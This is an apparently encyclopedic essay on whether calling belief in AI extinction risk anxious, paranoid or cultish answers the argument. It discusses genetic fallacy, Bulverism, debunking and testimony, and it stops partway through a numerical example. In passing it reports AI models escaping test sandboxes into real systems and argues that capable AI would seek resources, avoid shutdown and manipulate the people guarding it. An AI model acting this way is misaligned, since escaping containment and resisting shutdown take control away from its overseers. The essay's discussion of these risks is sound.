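# Pathologizing belief in AI risk, and whether it answers the argument

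## What the charge says and which belief it is aimed at

Belief in AI risk means thinking that advanced artificial intelligence has a non-negligible chance of causing human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. Many critics dispute it with arguments about computers, engineering and human institutions. Some instead, or in addition, attribute it to anxiety, depression, trauma, paranoia or life inside a cult. Defenders answer that the cause of a belief does not determine whether it is true. The dispute dates to at least 2023 and reached a mass audience in September 2026, after a resignation.

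### The Coxon resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, and explained why in a series of posts on X. He had worked for about three years on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a huge body of text, mostly at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and for the last four months at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", as Huamani (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’*. Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task.

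His central claim was that the people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted this claim along with endorsements from two Anthropic employees. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, said Coxon was correct and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, added that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

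The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and a week later *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduced the first of them, showing 169 million views. The content was not new, but *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports far fewer views for earlier resignation posts. Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million. This time politicians reacted within two days. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development.

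Some of the hostile replies concerned Coxon's credentials. The political commentator Ian Bremmer expressed surprise that anyone could reach so definite a conclusion after six weeks in the job, which was wrong about the job and left out the years at OpenAI. Others suspected advertising, since a product that could end the world must be a powerful product. Coxon had denied in advance that this was a "marketing stunt", and he told Axios, in its *Scoop* (2026), that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. (He still holds equity in OpenAI, so the point is good against one motive and weaker against another.)

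A further group of critics described the minds of the people who believe such things:

- On September 10 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, spoke of a "doom loop" and "fear of change", according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026).
- A day later came an editorial with its verdict in the headline, Issues & Insights' *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026).
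- On September 16 Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, traced the warnings to the history of the rationalists, a community devoted to clear thinking in which, on his telling, salvation stories and abusive experiments took root.
- On October 1 Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, attributed "paranoia" to some of the people working in AI labs and called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "completely deluded". Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reported the interview.

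Someone who calls the warning a sales pitch doubts that the speaker believes it, while someone who calls the speaker deluded accepts that the belief is sincere. A sceptic who accepts this still has to explain why well-informed people hold a view that the sceptic finds absurd. Coxon had also, in a way, invited the question by making the builders' beliefs his main news. A reader could accept every word of his central sentence and still think the builders were mistaken.

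### The argument for AI risk

Whether a remark about someone's mind answers their argument depends on what the argument is. Coxon's posts were a warning and left out most of the steps in his argument. The argument has roughly five premises when the gaps are filled in from what he, Hubinger and others have said, and each premise has a standard objection.

1. Developers will build AI systems that outperform people at nearly everything that brings power, such as scientific research, hacking and making money. Coxon expects this soon, in part through recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves its own abilities and then uses the improved abilities to do it again. Critics reply that the runaway version of this process is speculation, for which Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, sees no evidence today.

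2. Nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably pursue the goals that their makers intend. Researchers call this the alignment problem, and Hubinger wrote that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan" to solve it for superintelligence. LeCun's objection is that failures of control are ordinary engineering faults. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models had escaped from sandboxes, the closed environments in which companies test them, and had got into real computer systems. LeCun called the incidents "totally preventable" and the sandboxes "leaky and horribly designed".

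3. A very capable system with the wrong goals would try to gain resources and avoid shutdown, because resources and survival are useful for almost any goal. Against this, critics say that intelligence is one thing and a drive to dominate is another, so that a system could be brilliant and still want nothing beyond the task in hand. LeCun said of the escaped agents that they were doing exactly what people had asked of them.

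4. People would be unable to stop such a system, and the outcome would be extinction or permanent loss of control. The usual complaint is about missing detail: the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says he has never seen a sophisticated account of how superintelligence plus a motive gets to the death of every human (Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, makes the point at length).

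5. Competition will lead companies to build these systems before anyone has solved the alignment problem. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," Coxon told Axios. Michael's answer was that the free market, cooperation across the industry and work with government can mitigate the harms.

If all five hold, catastrophe follows. AI risk belief requires only that the chance of all five holding together is not negligible. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives each premise a probability of 60%, assuming the premises before it are true. The chance of all five is then 0.6 to the fifth power, or about 8%. At 90% for each premise it is 59%, and at 20% it is about one in 3,000.

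This calculation is crude, because catastrophe could arrive by a route that skips some of these steps, and few people on either side reach their opinion by multiplying. Still, it shows how two healthy people can read the same five sentences and reach very different conclusions, because moderate differences at each step compound. It also shows that a reply on the merits has to give a reason to lower at least one of the numbers by enough to matter.

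### p(doom) and "doomer"

People in the field call a person's stated probability of such a catastrophe their p(doom). Two p(doom)s are comparable only if they refer to the same event and the same deadline. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is for the death of all humans within ten years. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and later won a Nobel prize, has given 10% to 20% for an AI-driven catastrophe, which may cover more outcomes and a longer period. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, complained in Interconnects after the Coxon posts that people who talk about existential risk mean very different things by it. Someone who expects humans to survive but lose control of their affairs might report a high or low p(doom), depending on whether they count that as doom.

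"Doomer" is a label, usually hostile, for someone who holds AI risk belief strongly. It has no agreed threshold. Critics use it for people who put the risk at about one in ten and also for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book has the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Coxon rejects it. When a journalist accused him of "doomer posting", he replied that the word was "kind of insane", given what the chief executives of the AI companies say in public, as Gizmodo reported. (The habit of calling the other side's ideas mad evidently crosses party lines.)

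### What pathologizing is

To pathologize a belief is to describe it as a symptom of a disorder, or of an unhealthy state of mind or group. Pollak (2026), who works on delusions associated with AI use, warns against seeing the world "through the lens of pathology" where one might see variety, and admits he has caught himself doing it. He was referring to people who have spiritual or revelatory experiences with chatbots, but pathologizing belief in AI risk involves the same habit of describing an unusual conviction in clinical terms.

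Psychological explanation is a wider category than pathologizing, and covers any account that explains a belief by the person's mind, history or group instead of their reasons. Michael's "fear of change" is a psychological explanation but hardly a pathologizing one, since fear of change is common and not an illness. "Doomsday cult" does pathologize, and it is aimed at a group. LeCun's "paranoia" and "deluded" come from psychiatry, but in everyday speech "deluded" often just means "badly wrong". In that sense, the word expresses strong disagreement and gives no information about Amodei's health or about AI. Bremmer's jibe about six weeks in the job fits neither category, since it casts doubt on whether Coxon is in a position to know.

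### Distress, cause and truth

Remarks of this kind often combine three separate claims. The first is that the person is suffering, the second is that distress or group pressure produced the belief, and the third is that the belief is false. Any one of these can be true while the other two are false. In an invented example, Lena lives below a dam and believes that it is unsafe.

- *Distress only.* Lena has read the engineer's report, which records deep cracks, and she has slept badly ever since. She is suffering, but she got her belief from the report, and the cracks are real.
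- *Cause only.* Lena is cheerful and has read nothing. She says the dam is unsafe because all her friends say so and she would hate to be the odd one out. Group pressure produced her belief, and the cracks are real all the same.
- *Falsehood only.* Lena is calm and has studied the report with care. Unfortunately the engineer inspected the wrong dam, and hers is sound.

The same separation helps with the real case. LeCun's remark that "apparently people are having mental issues" has some support as a claim about distress. Forlini cites a *Financial Times* report that some staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute had sought counselling, taken time off or spoken publicly of their distress because they feared that their work could cause serious harm. But in that account the fear about AI led to the distress, just as Lena's bad nights came after the report.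 Showing that distress caused the belief would take different evidence, for instance that the staff were distressed before they came to the belief, or that colleagues who felt better stopped holding it.

The reason a belief spreads through a crowd also doesn't settle whether it is true. Lichtenberg attributes the reach of Coxon's posts to an "availability cascade", a process described by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein in which a claim seems more and more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. This explanation is fairly unflattering, but Lichtenberg adds that a cascade can amplify a true warning as readily as a false one, so 169 million views are not evidence for or against the warning.

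Belief in AI risk concerns a chance, so it is false only if that chance is negligible. Hubinger gave a figure of more than 10%, which leaves a large probability that everyone lives, so humanity's survival to 2036 would not by itself refute that estimate. The Issues & Insights editorial compared Coxon's warning with Paul Ehrlich's 1970 prediction that 100 to 200 million people a year would starve over the following decade. Coxon's warning is harder to refute because it reported what people think could happen, whereas Ehrlich said what would happen and could be proved wrong within ten years. Sceptics have reason to be annoyed by this difficulty, which is convenient for believers.

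### Who explains the belief psychologically

Investors were pathologizing belief in AI risk well before 2026. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board briefly removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen reposted a thread that began with another founder's message to "doomer people". The message, reported by Fortune (2023), told them that everybody was now ready to throw them out of "polite sane person company", but gave no argument about AI alongside that line.

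Some critics who pathologize the belief also argue against it, and bare dismissals like these may not even be typical. LeCun spoke of paranoia in the same interview in which he made his case about badly designed sandboxes. Michael followed "doom loop" with reasons to think the harms are manageable. Even the "Doomsday Cult" editorial argues that experts have forecast ruin many times and been wrong. Whether weak or strong, that argument is about the forecast and doesn't depend on the believers' state of mind. The psychologist Steven Pinker denies an accusation of personal attacks and says he has mainly offered reasons why AI might not be so dangerous. Alexander (2026) disputes that description in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*.

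Journalists have offered explanations too. In October 2026, the science writer Philip Ball wrote in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry had "groomed" the public to respond with alarm. In his view, the companies spent years promoting a myth of super-smart men whose inventions ordinary people can't understand, and now seem to believe it themselves. His account combines the advertising charge with the psychological one.

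People who worry about AI also explain their opponents and colleagues in this way. Coxon told Axios that there sometimes seems to be "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China" inside the labs, and that it helps people justify pressing ahead. He was explaining why they race, while LeCun was explaining why they are afraid, but both used the word "paranoia", which doesn't settle whether the fear is justified in either case.

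## Why the cause of a belief does not settle whether it is true

Defenders of belief in AI risk are logically correct that a psychological explanation of the belief does not settle whether AI is dangerous, but this proves less than some of them think.

### The argument written out

Critics seldom set out the psychological dismissal as an argument, which makes it hard to assess. In full it would run like this:

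1. X believes P.
2. Psychological state S caused X to believe P.
3. Therefore P is false.

Here P might be "advanced AI has a non-negligible chance of causing human extinction", and S might be anxiety. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. This one is invalid. Suppose Tom, an anxious man, becomes convinced halfway to work that he left the stove on. Anxiety caused the belief, since he has the same thought most mornings, but today the stove is on. Both premises are then true and the conclusion is false.

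The argument would be valid with the extra premise that beliefs caused by S are always false. But a single true belief caused by S refutes that premise, and Tom's case provides one for anxiety. Suppose also that anxiety leads one person to believe that AI is dangerous and leads another, who can't bear the thought, to believe that it isn't. If beliefs caused by anxiety are always false, both people are wrong, which is impossible. The premise therefore fails for any state of mind that can lead some people to a belief and others to its denial.

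A critic can weaken the claim to "usually false" and conclude only that P is probably false. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, accepts this pattern of argument as reasonable but thinks that people can very rarely use it with any plausibility. It requires an "anti-reliable" process, one that produces false beliefs much more often than true ones, and merely unreliable processes are far more common. A magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, is right about half the time, so learning that someone consulted one is no evidence that their belief is false. Klement puts wishful thinking in the same class. To find anti-reliable processes, he has to turn to teenagers determined to disagree with their parents about everything, and to trust in astrologers who make very detailed predictions.

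A critic could fairly say that an anxious person is more like the astrologer than the eight-ball, because most predicted catastrophes don't happen and someone who keeps predicting them will usually be wrong. But the anxious person is wrong because catastrophes are rare, and a calm person who drew the same predictions out of a hat would do just as badly. A prediction from a worrier who is nearly always wrong can even be weak evidence for the catastrophe, as an example with invented figures shows.

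Suppose that 10 of a country's 1,000 bridges have a dangerous crack. An anxious engineer reports all 10, along with half of the 990 sound ones. Of her 505 reports, 495 are false alarms, so about 98% of the beliefs her anxiety produces are false. Yet a bridge she has reported has about a 2% chance of a dangerous crack, compared with 1% for a bridge picked at random, so her report is weak evidence of a crack. It would be evidence against a crack only if she reported sound bridges at a higher rate than cracked ones, and it is hard to see why anxiety would have that effect.

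In a few unusual cases, the origin of a belief does settle whether it is true. Srinivasan (2019), in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, mentions a belief that someone got from an all-knowing deity who always lies. Klement points to beliefs about their own causes. "My worry about AI has nothing to do with my mood" is false if mood caused the worry. People do say things like this, and a psychologist could in principle refute such a claim, but the refutation would be about the worrier, not about AI.

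### The genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is inferring that a claim is true or false solely from the origin of the belief in it. ("Genetic" here refers to origins.) The temptation to reason this way is ancient. Srinivasan quotes the Greek philosopher Xenophanes, who remarked that if horses and cattle could paint, they would paint gods that looked like horses and cattle. He implied that the Greeks believed in human-looking gods because they were human themselves. Srinivasan grants that this feels damaging to the belief, but the gods might still look human.

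In *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902), the psychologist William James conceded that religious people are often neurotic, but he criticised "medical materialism", his term for condemning religion on that account. He held that all states of mind depend on the nervous system. If so, unbelief has a neural cause too, and such a cause can't by itself discredit one side and not the other.

Srinivasan credits the term to a 1934 textbook by Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel, although the philosopher Mortimer Adler had complained of "the fallacy of genetic interpretation" in a book review eight years earlier. Cohen and Nagel had something fairly narrow in mind. One of the mistakes they described was to suppose that the history of a science can take the place of an analysis of its logical structure. In 1938 Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, drew the related distinction between the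 "context of discovery", meaning how someone arrived at a theory, and the "context of justification", meaning whether the theory is well supported. He seems to have had a pressing motive. The Nazis condemned theories of "Jewish origin", his own among them, and he wrote the book in Istanbul after losing his post in Berlin. (To accept or reject his distinction because of that motive would, of course, be to ignore it.)

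*Why the genetic fallacy is not a fallacy* (2021), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, uses the example of smoking restrictions in Nazi Germany. It would be silly to oppose smoking bans because the Nazis had them, since there is overwhelming independent evidence that smoking is harmful. The example is persuasive because that evidence is so strong. Nobody has comparable evidence about superintelligence either way, which is probably part of why people turn to psychology when they discuss it.

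### Freud on illusion and error

Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, gave a psychological explanation of religion in *The Future of an Illusion* (1927). He called a belief an illusion when wish-fulfilment is a prominent part of its motivation, but he added that an illusion is "not necessarily an error". For example, a poor girl may believe that a prince will come and fetch her home, and Freud noted that some such cases have occurred. Aristotle's belief that vermin develop out of dung was an error but not an illusion, because no wish motivated it.

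Freud reserved the word "delusion" for something closer to illness, and considered conflict with reality essential to it. But a delusion may not have to be false, since psychiatrists discuss the case of a jealous husband whose delusion that his wife is unfaithful turns out to be true.

Freud distinguished illusions, which are beliefs motivated by wishes, from errors, but he did not keep the two entirely separate. He declined to judge whether religious doctrines are true, then remarked how odd it is that they are "just as we should wish". That is a reasonable ground for suspicion when a belief is welcome. Extinction does not seem welcome, so a critic who wants to use Freud's method on belief in AI risk must first find a hidden wish, perhaps a wish to be important. The hope that AI will cure every disease fits Freud's definition of an illusion much more easily. It may still come true, as may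 the hope of the girl in Freud's example that a prince will marry her.

Freud also said that his case against the truth of religion did not rely on psychoanalysis, and that others had made it before him. He had added only a psychological explanation of why the belief was so strong, and he did not think this explanation replaced the argument.

### Bulverism

The British writer and Christian apologist C. S. Lewis thought that most people who used Freud's method skipped the argument about whether a belief was true. He called this habit "Bulverism" in an essay that Futility Closet (2023) dates to 1941 and that the website Fish Eaters reproduces in full. Lewis named it after an imaginary founder, Ezekiel Bulver, who at the age of five hears his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother answers, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver concludes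 that an argument does not have to include refutation, and Lewis has him become one of the makers of the twentieth century.

In C. S. Lewis's essay "Bulverism", a father argues that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his wife replies that he says so because he is a man. The father was right, and anyone could have checked with a ruler. Lewis's rule is to prove that an opponent is wrong before explaining how he came to be wrong. Bulverism is assuming the error and going straight to the explanation.

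Bulverism differs slightly from the genetic fallacy described above. Someone who commits the genetic fallacy infers that a belief is false from what caused it, while a Bulverist assumes from the start that it is false. The question "Why do so many clever people fall for AI doom?" is Bulverist because anyone who tries to answer it has already accepted that those people are mistaken. Critics have also accused Valentine, a writer who traces fear of AI doom to trauma and addiction, of Bulverism.

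Freudians and Marxists of Lewis's day said that hidden motives taint other people's thoughts. Lewis replied that if all thoughts are tainted, Freudianism and Marxism are too, and that if a taint doesn't make their thoughts untrue, it doesn't make anyone else's untrue either. The only way out is to say that some thoughts are tainted and others aren't, and then somebody has to find out which. Lewis compared this to a man who has done his accounts and believes that he has a large balance at the bank. Examining his mind for wishful thinking will never show whether the money is there, so somebody has to do the sum. If his sum is wrong, it may then be interesting to ask what led him to make the mistake.

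The bank balance example suits Lewis's rule very well because anyone can check the sum. The argument for AI risk has five disputed premises, and no one can settle them to everybody's satisfaction. Read strictly, his rule would forbid psychological explanation in almost every live controversy, since neither side agrees that it has been shown to be wrong. A milder rule is easier to defend, under which critics must give their reasons first and can't substitute a psychological explanation for them. By that standard, LeCun's talk of paranoia is at least not pure Bulverism, because he also argued that the escaped agents were a product of bad engineering, though the talk of paranoia doesn't strengthen that argument.

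Lewis also made a stronger claim than the rule requires. He said that a belief which can be explained entirely by causes is worthless, and used this to argue that reason must have a supernatural source. A reader can reject both the claim and the argument and still accept what he said about the bank. Even if a neuroscientist could trace every physical cause of the man's arithmetic, the total would still be either right or wrong.

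Lewis was surely right that each side can explain away the other's beliefs by pointing to motives. He had heard that comfortable clergymen preached heaven to keep workers quiet, and he replied that modern people had every reason to want there to be no eternal sanctions. In the debate over AI risk, sceptics can say that believers are frightened because they want to matter, and believers can say that sceptics are calm because they own shares. Either explanation could be true of a given person, but neither helps us find out what a superintelligence would do.

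### Ad hominem arguments and poisoning the well

An ad hominem argument is directed at a person instead of their argument. People often use the label for any rude remark, so it helps to distinguish the main kinds from each other and from the genetic fallacy. The examples are invented.

| Name | What the speaker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic fallacy | Infers that a claim is false from where the belief came from | "You got that from *The Terminator*, so AI will never turn on us." |
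| Abusive ad hominem | Rejects an argument because of the arguer's character or state of mind | "She's a neurotic, so her argument about AI takeover is no good." |
| Circumstantial ad hominem | Rejects an argument because of the arguer's interests or situation | "He owns shares in an AI company, so his case that AI is safe must be wrong." |
| Poisoning the well | Discredits someone in advance, so that the audience discounts whatever they say | "Before she speaks, remember that doomers always exaggerate." |

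Textbooks disagree on how the genetic fallacy relates to ad hominem. Klement notes that some logicians classify the genetic fallacy as a kind of ad hominem, while the Friesian School's *Forms of the Genetic Fallacy* treats ad hominem as a form of the genetic fallacy. The practical difference is that the genetic fallacy requires an account of how the belief arose, which personal abuse doesn't. An insult is a fallacy only if someone draws a conclusion from it.

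A person's circumstances can also make their belief seem more credible than they should. Klement imagines a politician who adopts a position on gun control because, according to a study, she can't be elected otherwise, and then a case in which the position loses her donations instead. Voters might applaud her courage in the second case, but it would be just as fallacious to infer that she is right. Similarly, Coxon's decision to give up his unvested Anthropic shares is some evidence that he meant what he said, but not that a superintelligence would kill anyone.

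Critics often complain that AI executives warn of extinction but keep building AI. Lewis writes in another essay that only a fool would discount a doctor's warnings about alcoholic poisoning because the doctor drank too much. The executives' conduct may be a reason to doubt their sincerity or judgment, but the danger, if there is one, doesn't depend on either.

### Three hard cases

A man with severe health anxiety has been sure every year for six years that he has cancer, and this year he has it. His doctor says that this is just his anxiety again. The doctor may be right about the cause of the belief but is wrong about the tumour. Defenders of AI risk belief need this example, but it is slightly awkward for them because the man was right by luck, and nothing in it suggests that anyone should trust his opinion next year. It does show that he needed a scan to find out whether he had cancer,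 however well his doctor understood his character.

A psychological state can cause someone to hold a belief for which they also have excellent evidence. For example, an anxious bridge engineer can't sleep unless she has inspected every joint three times, though her colleagues inspect each joint once. On the third inspection she finds a crack and photographs it. Her anxiety caused her belief, in the sense that she would not have found the crack without it, but the crack caused the belief too. A critic who cites only her anxiety therefore explains her belief incompletely. In Reichenbach's terms, her anxiety belongs to the context of discovery and her photograph to the context of justification, so a colleague who wants to dispute her report has to look at the photograph.

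The third case is a calm person who is wrong. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, responded to the extinction scenario by asking whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was saying that AI does pose an existential risk, according to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025). He is an imperfect example, because his later worry was mainly about malicious use, and both views could be correct. Hinton and LeCun are a stronger example. The paper notes that their assessments differ so widely that at least one set of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong, and their composure doesn't show which one. "He is calm, so AI is safe" is invalid for the same reason as "she is anxious, so AI is safe".

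### The limit of the reply

Pointing out that a belief's cause does not settle its truth shows that a belief dismissed on psychological grounds may still be true, but gives no reason to think it is. If a woman's p(doom) was 8% before a critic called her paranoid, it should be 8% afterwards. It would also be a mistake to conclude that AI must be dangerous because the critic used a fallacy, since people often give bad arguments for true conclusions.

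Sceptics also have arguments that don't depend on psychology. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct three popular arguments against focusing on existential risk from AI, and none of them has a premise about the believers' mental health. In one, the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, a dangerous superintelligence would have to pass several points at which people could stop it. Someone would have to build it, give it control of the resources it needs and perhaps let it near weapons, and people could still try to switch it off. If people can intervene at every such point, they can prevent the catastrophe. Swoboda and colleagues are not convinced by the later checkpoints, because a superintelligence might manipulate the people guarding them. This disagreement is about AI, and the two sides could argue it without knowing anything about each other's psychology.

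According to the Distraction Argument, another of the three, talk of existential risk draws attention away from the harm that AI does now. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for this. Even if it were true, it would concern the effects of the talk, and the risk could still be large, just as it could be large even if the people who fear it are anxious.

The reply also leaves a critic with two weaker options. The critic can make a debunking argument, which concludes that a belief is unjustified but not that it is false, or can give the believer's testimony less weight. Tom's wife hears about the stove most mornings. She can't infer from his anxiety that the stove is off, but she might reasonably want more than his word before she turns the car round.

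## When the cause of a belief does count against it

A critic can concede that anxiety doesn't make belief in AI risk false and still argue that it makes the belief worthless as evidence. People often reason this way. If a fuel gauge is stuck at "full", the tank may still be full, but a sensible driver stops relying on the gauge and checks the fuel level some other way.

### The debunking argument

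A debunking argument treats a belief like the reading on a stuck gauge. It concludes that the belief is unjustified because the process that produced it does not track the truth. Aimed at AI risk belief, it runs like this:

1. A process S, such as an anxious temperament, explains why X believes that AI is dangerous.
2. S would have produced this belief whether or not AI was dangerous.
3. If a process would have produced a belief whether or not it was true, the fact that someone holds the belief is no evidence for it.
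4. Therefore X's belief is no evidence that AI is dangerous, and if X has nothing else to go on, X is not justified in holding it.

A single anxious person who turns out to be right does not refute this argument. Premise 3 is fairly safe, although philosophers argue about exactly how to describe the fault in such a process. The first two premises are harder to establish because they are factual claims about X, and critics seldom offer much support for them.

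Premise 2 is especially hard to establish. It is false of the anxious engineer who photographed a crack, since without the crack she would have thought the bridge was sound. To support the premise in the case of AI, a critic has to say what X would have believed if AI were safe. Nobody can observe that, but X's other opinions offer a clue. If X has also predicted ruin from phone masts, the millennium bug and every new strain of flu, X would probably fear AI even if it were safe. Someone who worries about AI but not about asteroids or volcanoes is responding to something specific to AI, though that may only be films about it.

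### When an influence is a problem

Philosophers have studied debunking arguments closely in ethics. In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, Kahane (2011) examines attempts to undermine moral beliefs by pointing to their evolutionary origins. For example, one might argue that evolution would have given parents a strong sense of duty to their children whether or not they have any special duty to them. Kahane points out that such arguments presuppose objectivism, the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. Without such facts, there would be nothing for our evolved moral beliefs to get wrong. Belief in AI risk doesn't raise this difficulty, because whether a machine would kill everyone doesn't depend on anyone's attitude to the question.

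Kahane's other objection applies better to AI risk. People use debunking arguments in ethics to reject particular moral beliefs, and he argues that this use is incompatible with a more sweeping argument that would debunk evaluative beliefs in general. A critic who dismisses belief in AI risk by blaming emotion in general has a similar problem, because emotion influences the critic's own forecast too. Lewis raised much the same objection against the Freudians.

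The words "you just believe that because" can also introduce a good reason. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that an acquaintance's baby is a boy because one remembers that his name is Owen. The memory both causes the belief and justifies it. Likewise, "Coxon only believes it because he spent three years training these models" gives a cause of his belief, but it sounds more like a reason to trust the belief than a criticism of it.

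Other causes are plainly not reasons. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. Cohen later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept a distinction between statements that are true by meaning alone and statements that are true because of how the world is. Those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen was disturbed that he seemed, in some sense, to believe in the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, which is no reason to think it sound.

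White holds that Cohen should be disturbed that capable people disagree with him, but that the history of his own belief gives him no further reason to be. Vavova replies with cases in which nobody disagrees. If a dictator had brainwashed an entire population, a citizen who found out would have reason to doubt the official beliefs even though everyone shared them.

Suppose a critic tells a researcher worried about AI risk that her worry comes from her temperament. If White is right, the remark gives her no more reason for doubt than she already had from knowing that LeCun and others disagree with her. But the dictator case makes Vavova's view more plausible, so the remark could in principle give her a new reason for doubt.

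Vavova's own proposal starts from a thought experiment. A participant watches a short video and then reads some data on whether pets help chronically ill elderly patients. She finds the data overwhelming and buys her grandmother a puppy. The experimenters then email her to say that the video contained subliminal messages for half of the participants, and that everyone in that half came to believe what the messages suggested. They can't tell her which half she was in.

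She can't defend her belief by arguing that pet therapy works and that she must therefore have seen the harmless video, because the email casts doubt on her reading of the data. Someone may have secretly primed the experimenter too, but he has no evidence of this and can carry on as before. Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief itself or the arguments for it.

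The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin takes a more relaxed view, on which people whose evidence supports a belief can consider themselves lucky that their upbringing inclined them towards it. Vavova objects that someone who learns that a hypnotist made her believe that Portland is the capital of Maine surely ought to doubt it. She also rejects a rule stricter than her own, which requires people to revise a belief whenever they lack independent reason to think themselves reliable. No one can provide such a reason for all their beliefs at once, so this rule leads to doubting everything.

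Vavova's rule applies to both sides in the AI debate. If a critic says only that fear *might* be causing the researcher's worry, the researcher need not change her mind, because that possibility applies to everybody. If the critic has evidence that half the people in the researcher's position misjudge such arguments, she ought to become less confident, even if she goes over the arguments again and finds them as convincing as ever.

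### Testimony and argument

Someone's belief in a claim serves as testimony, which is evidence for a listener only if that person seems reliable. Debunking the belief weakens the testimony by casting doubt on the person's reliability, but it doesn't affect any argument the person has also given for the claim.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, explains the difference with a listener called Arthur. A famous geologist makes a surprising claim about rocks, and Arthur judges it 90% probable. A fourteen-year-old boy with a long arrest record and occasional psychotic episodes makes an equally surprising claim, and Arthur judges it 10% probable. Arthur is being sensible, and it is fair for him to consider the boy's mental health. But suppose both speakers then present full and equally good technical cases, and Arthur checks the references and finds them in order. If he can follow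 the details, the geologist now has only a small advantage, if any.

This is an example of screening off. Fact A screens off fact B when someone who already knows A learns nothing more about the question from B. Yudkowsky illustrates it with a garden sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night. While it is running, there is a 90% chance that the pavement is slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90%, and learning that it is also night makes no difference, because night is relevant only in making the sprinkler more likely to be on.

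Expert opinion fits the same pattern. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts who come across those arguments tend to believe it. An expert's belief is therefore a sign that good arguments exist, and the arguments are a sign that the claim is true. For a listener who already has the arguments,

P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument).

In words, the claim is as probable given the argument and the expert's belief as it is given the argument alone.

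If a listener can fully assess the argument for AI risk, it doesn't matter to her whether the person who presented it is depressed or has won a Nobel prize. Believers who point out that Hinton is worried are offering testimony, which should carry less weight with people who have worked through the argument themselves.

Yudkowsky admits that nobody can entirely avoid relying on authority in practice. An expert is more likely to know of counterevidence that an argument leaves out, and some steps in an argument require judgement that takes decades to develop. He would give slightly more weight to a statement about probability from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than to the same statement from himself. The first reader to comment on the essay objected that speakers very rarely give their full technical case, and that the arguments they do give are often a small fraction of what convinced them. Yudkowsky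 agreed, but thought that people generally trust authority too much when they could partly assess the arguments themselves. He made an exception for global warming, where there are so many observations that a layman will do worse by trying to check them than by trying to choose the right authority.

Checking only part of an argument is risky because a single flaw can ruin it, and a partial check may miss that flaw. Another reader, writing 17 years later, pointed out that popular cranks often win debates with experts because audiences wrongly believe they can follow all the technical arguments. The blogger Scott Alexander describes the same problem in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. He had read arguments for conflicting accounts of ancient history, and each account had seemed practically proven. Since they couldn't all be right, he concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and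 decided to believe the professors.

People can judge AI risk for themselves up to a point. Anyone can follow the five premises, but it is hard to quantify the alignment problem without some experience of how models behave in training, which Coxon has and most of his readers lack. His central claim, about what the builders of AI believe, was almost entirely testimony. Readers who relied on it were entitled to ask how reliable those builders are, and the builders' state of mind is relevant to that question.

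A speaker's past reasoning is usually a better guide to their reliability than a guess about their mood. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines Yudkowsky's record. Its main claim about "fast take-off", a sudden leap to superhuman AI, is that high confidence in one would have been unreasonable in the early or mid-2000s. The arguments at the time had significant gaps, and people who expected a fast take-off had not yet dealt with many possible arguments for a slow one. The same criticism would apply to an optimistic forecaster who reasoned this way.

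### One alarmed expert, in numbers

An example with invented figures shows how much a listener should concede to a debunking argument. Suppose she can't assess the technical arguments, so she has to rely on testimony. Before hearing from any expert, she puts the probability of a serious risk from AI at 10%, which is her prior. She thinks an expert who has studied the evidence has a 60% chance of being alarmed if the risk is real and a 20% chance if it isn't.

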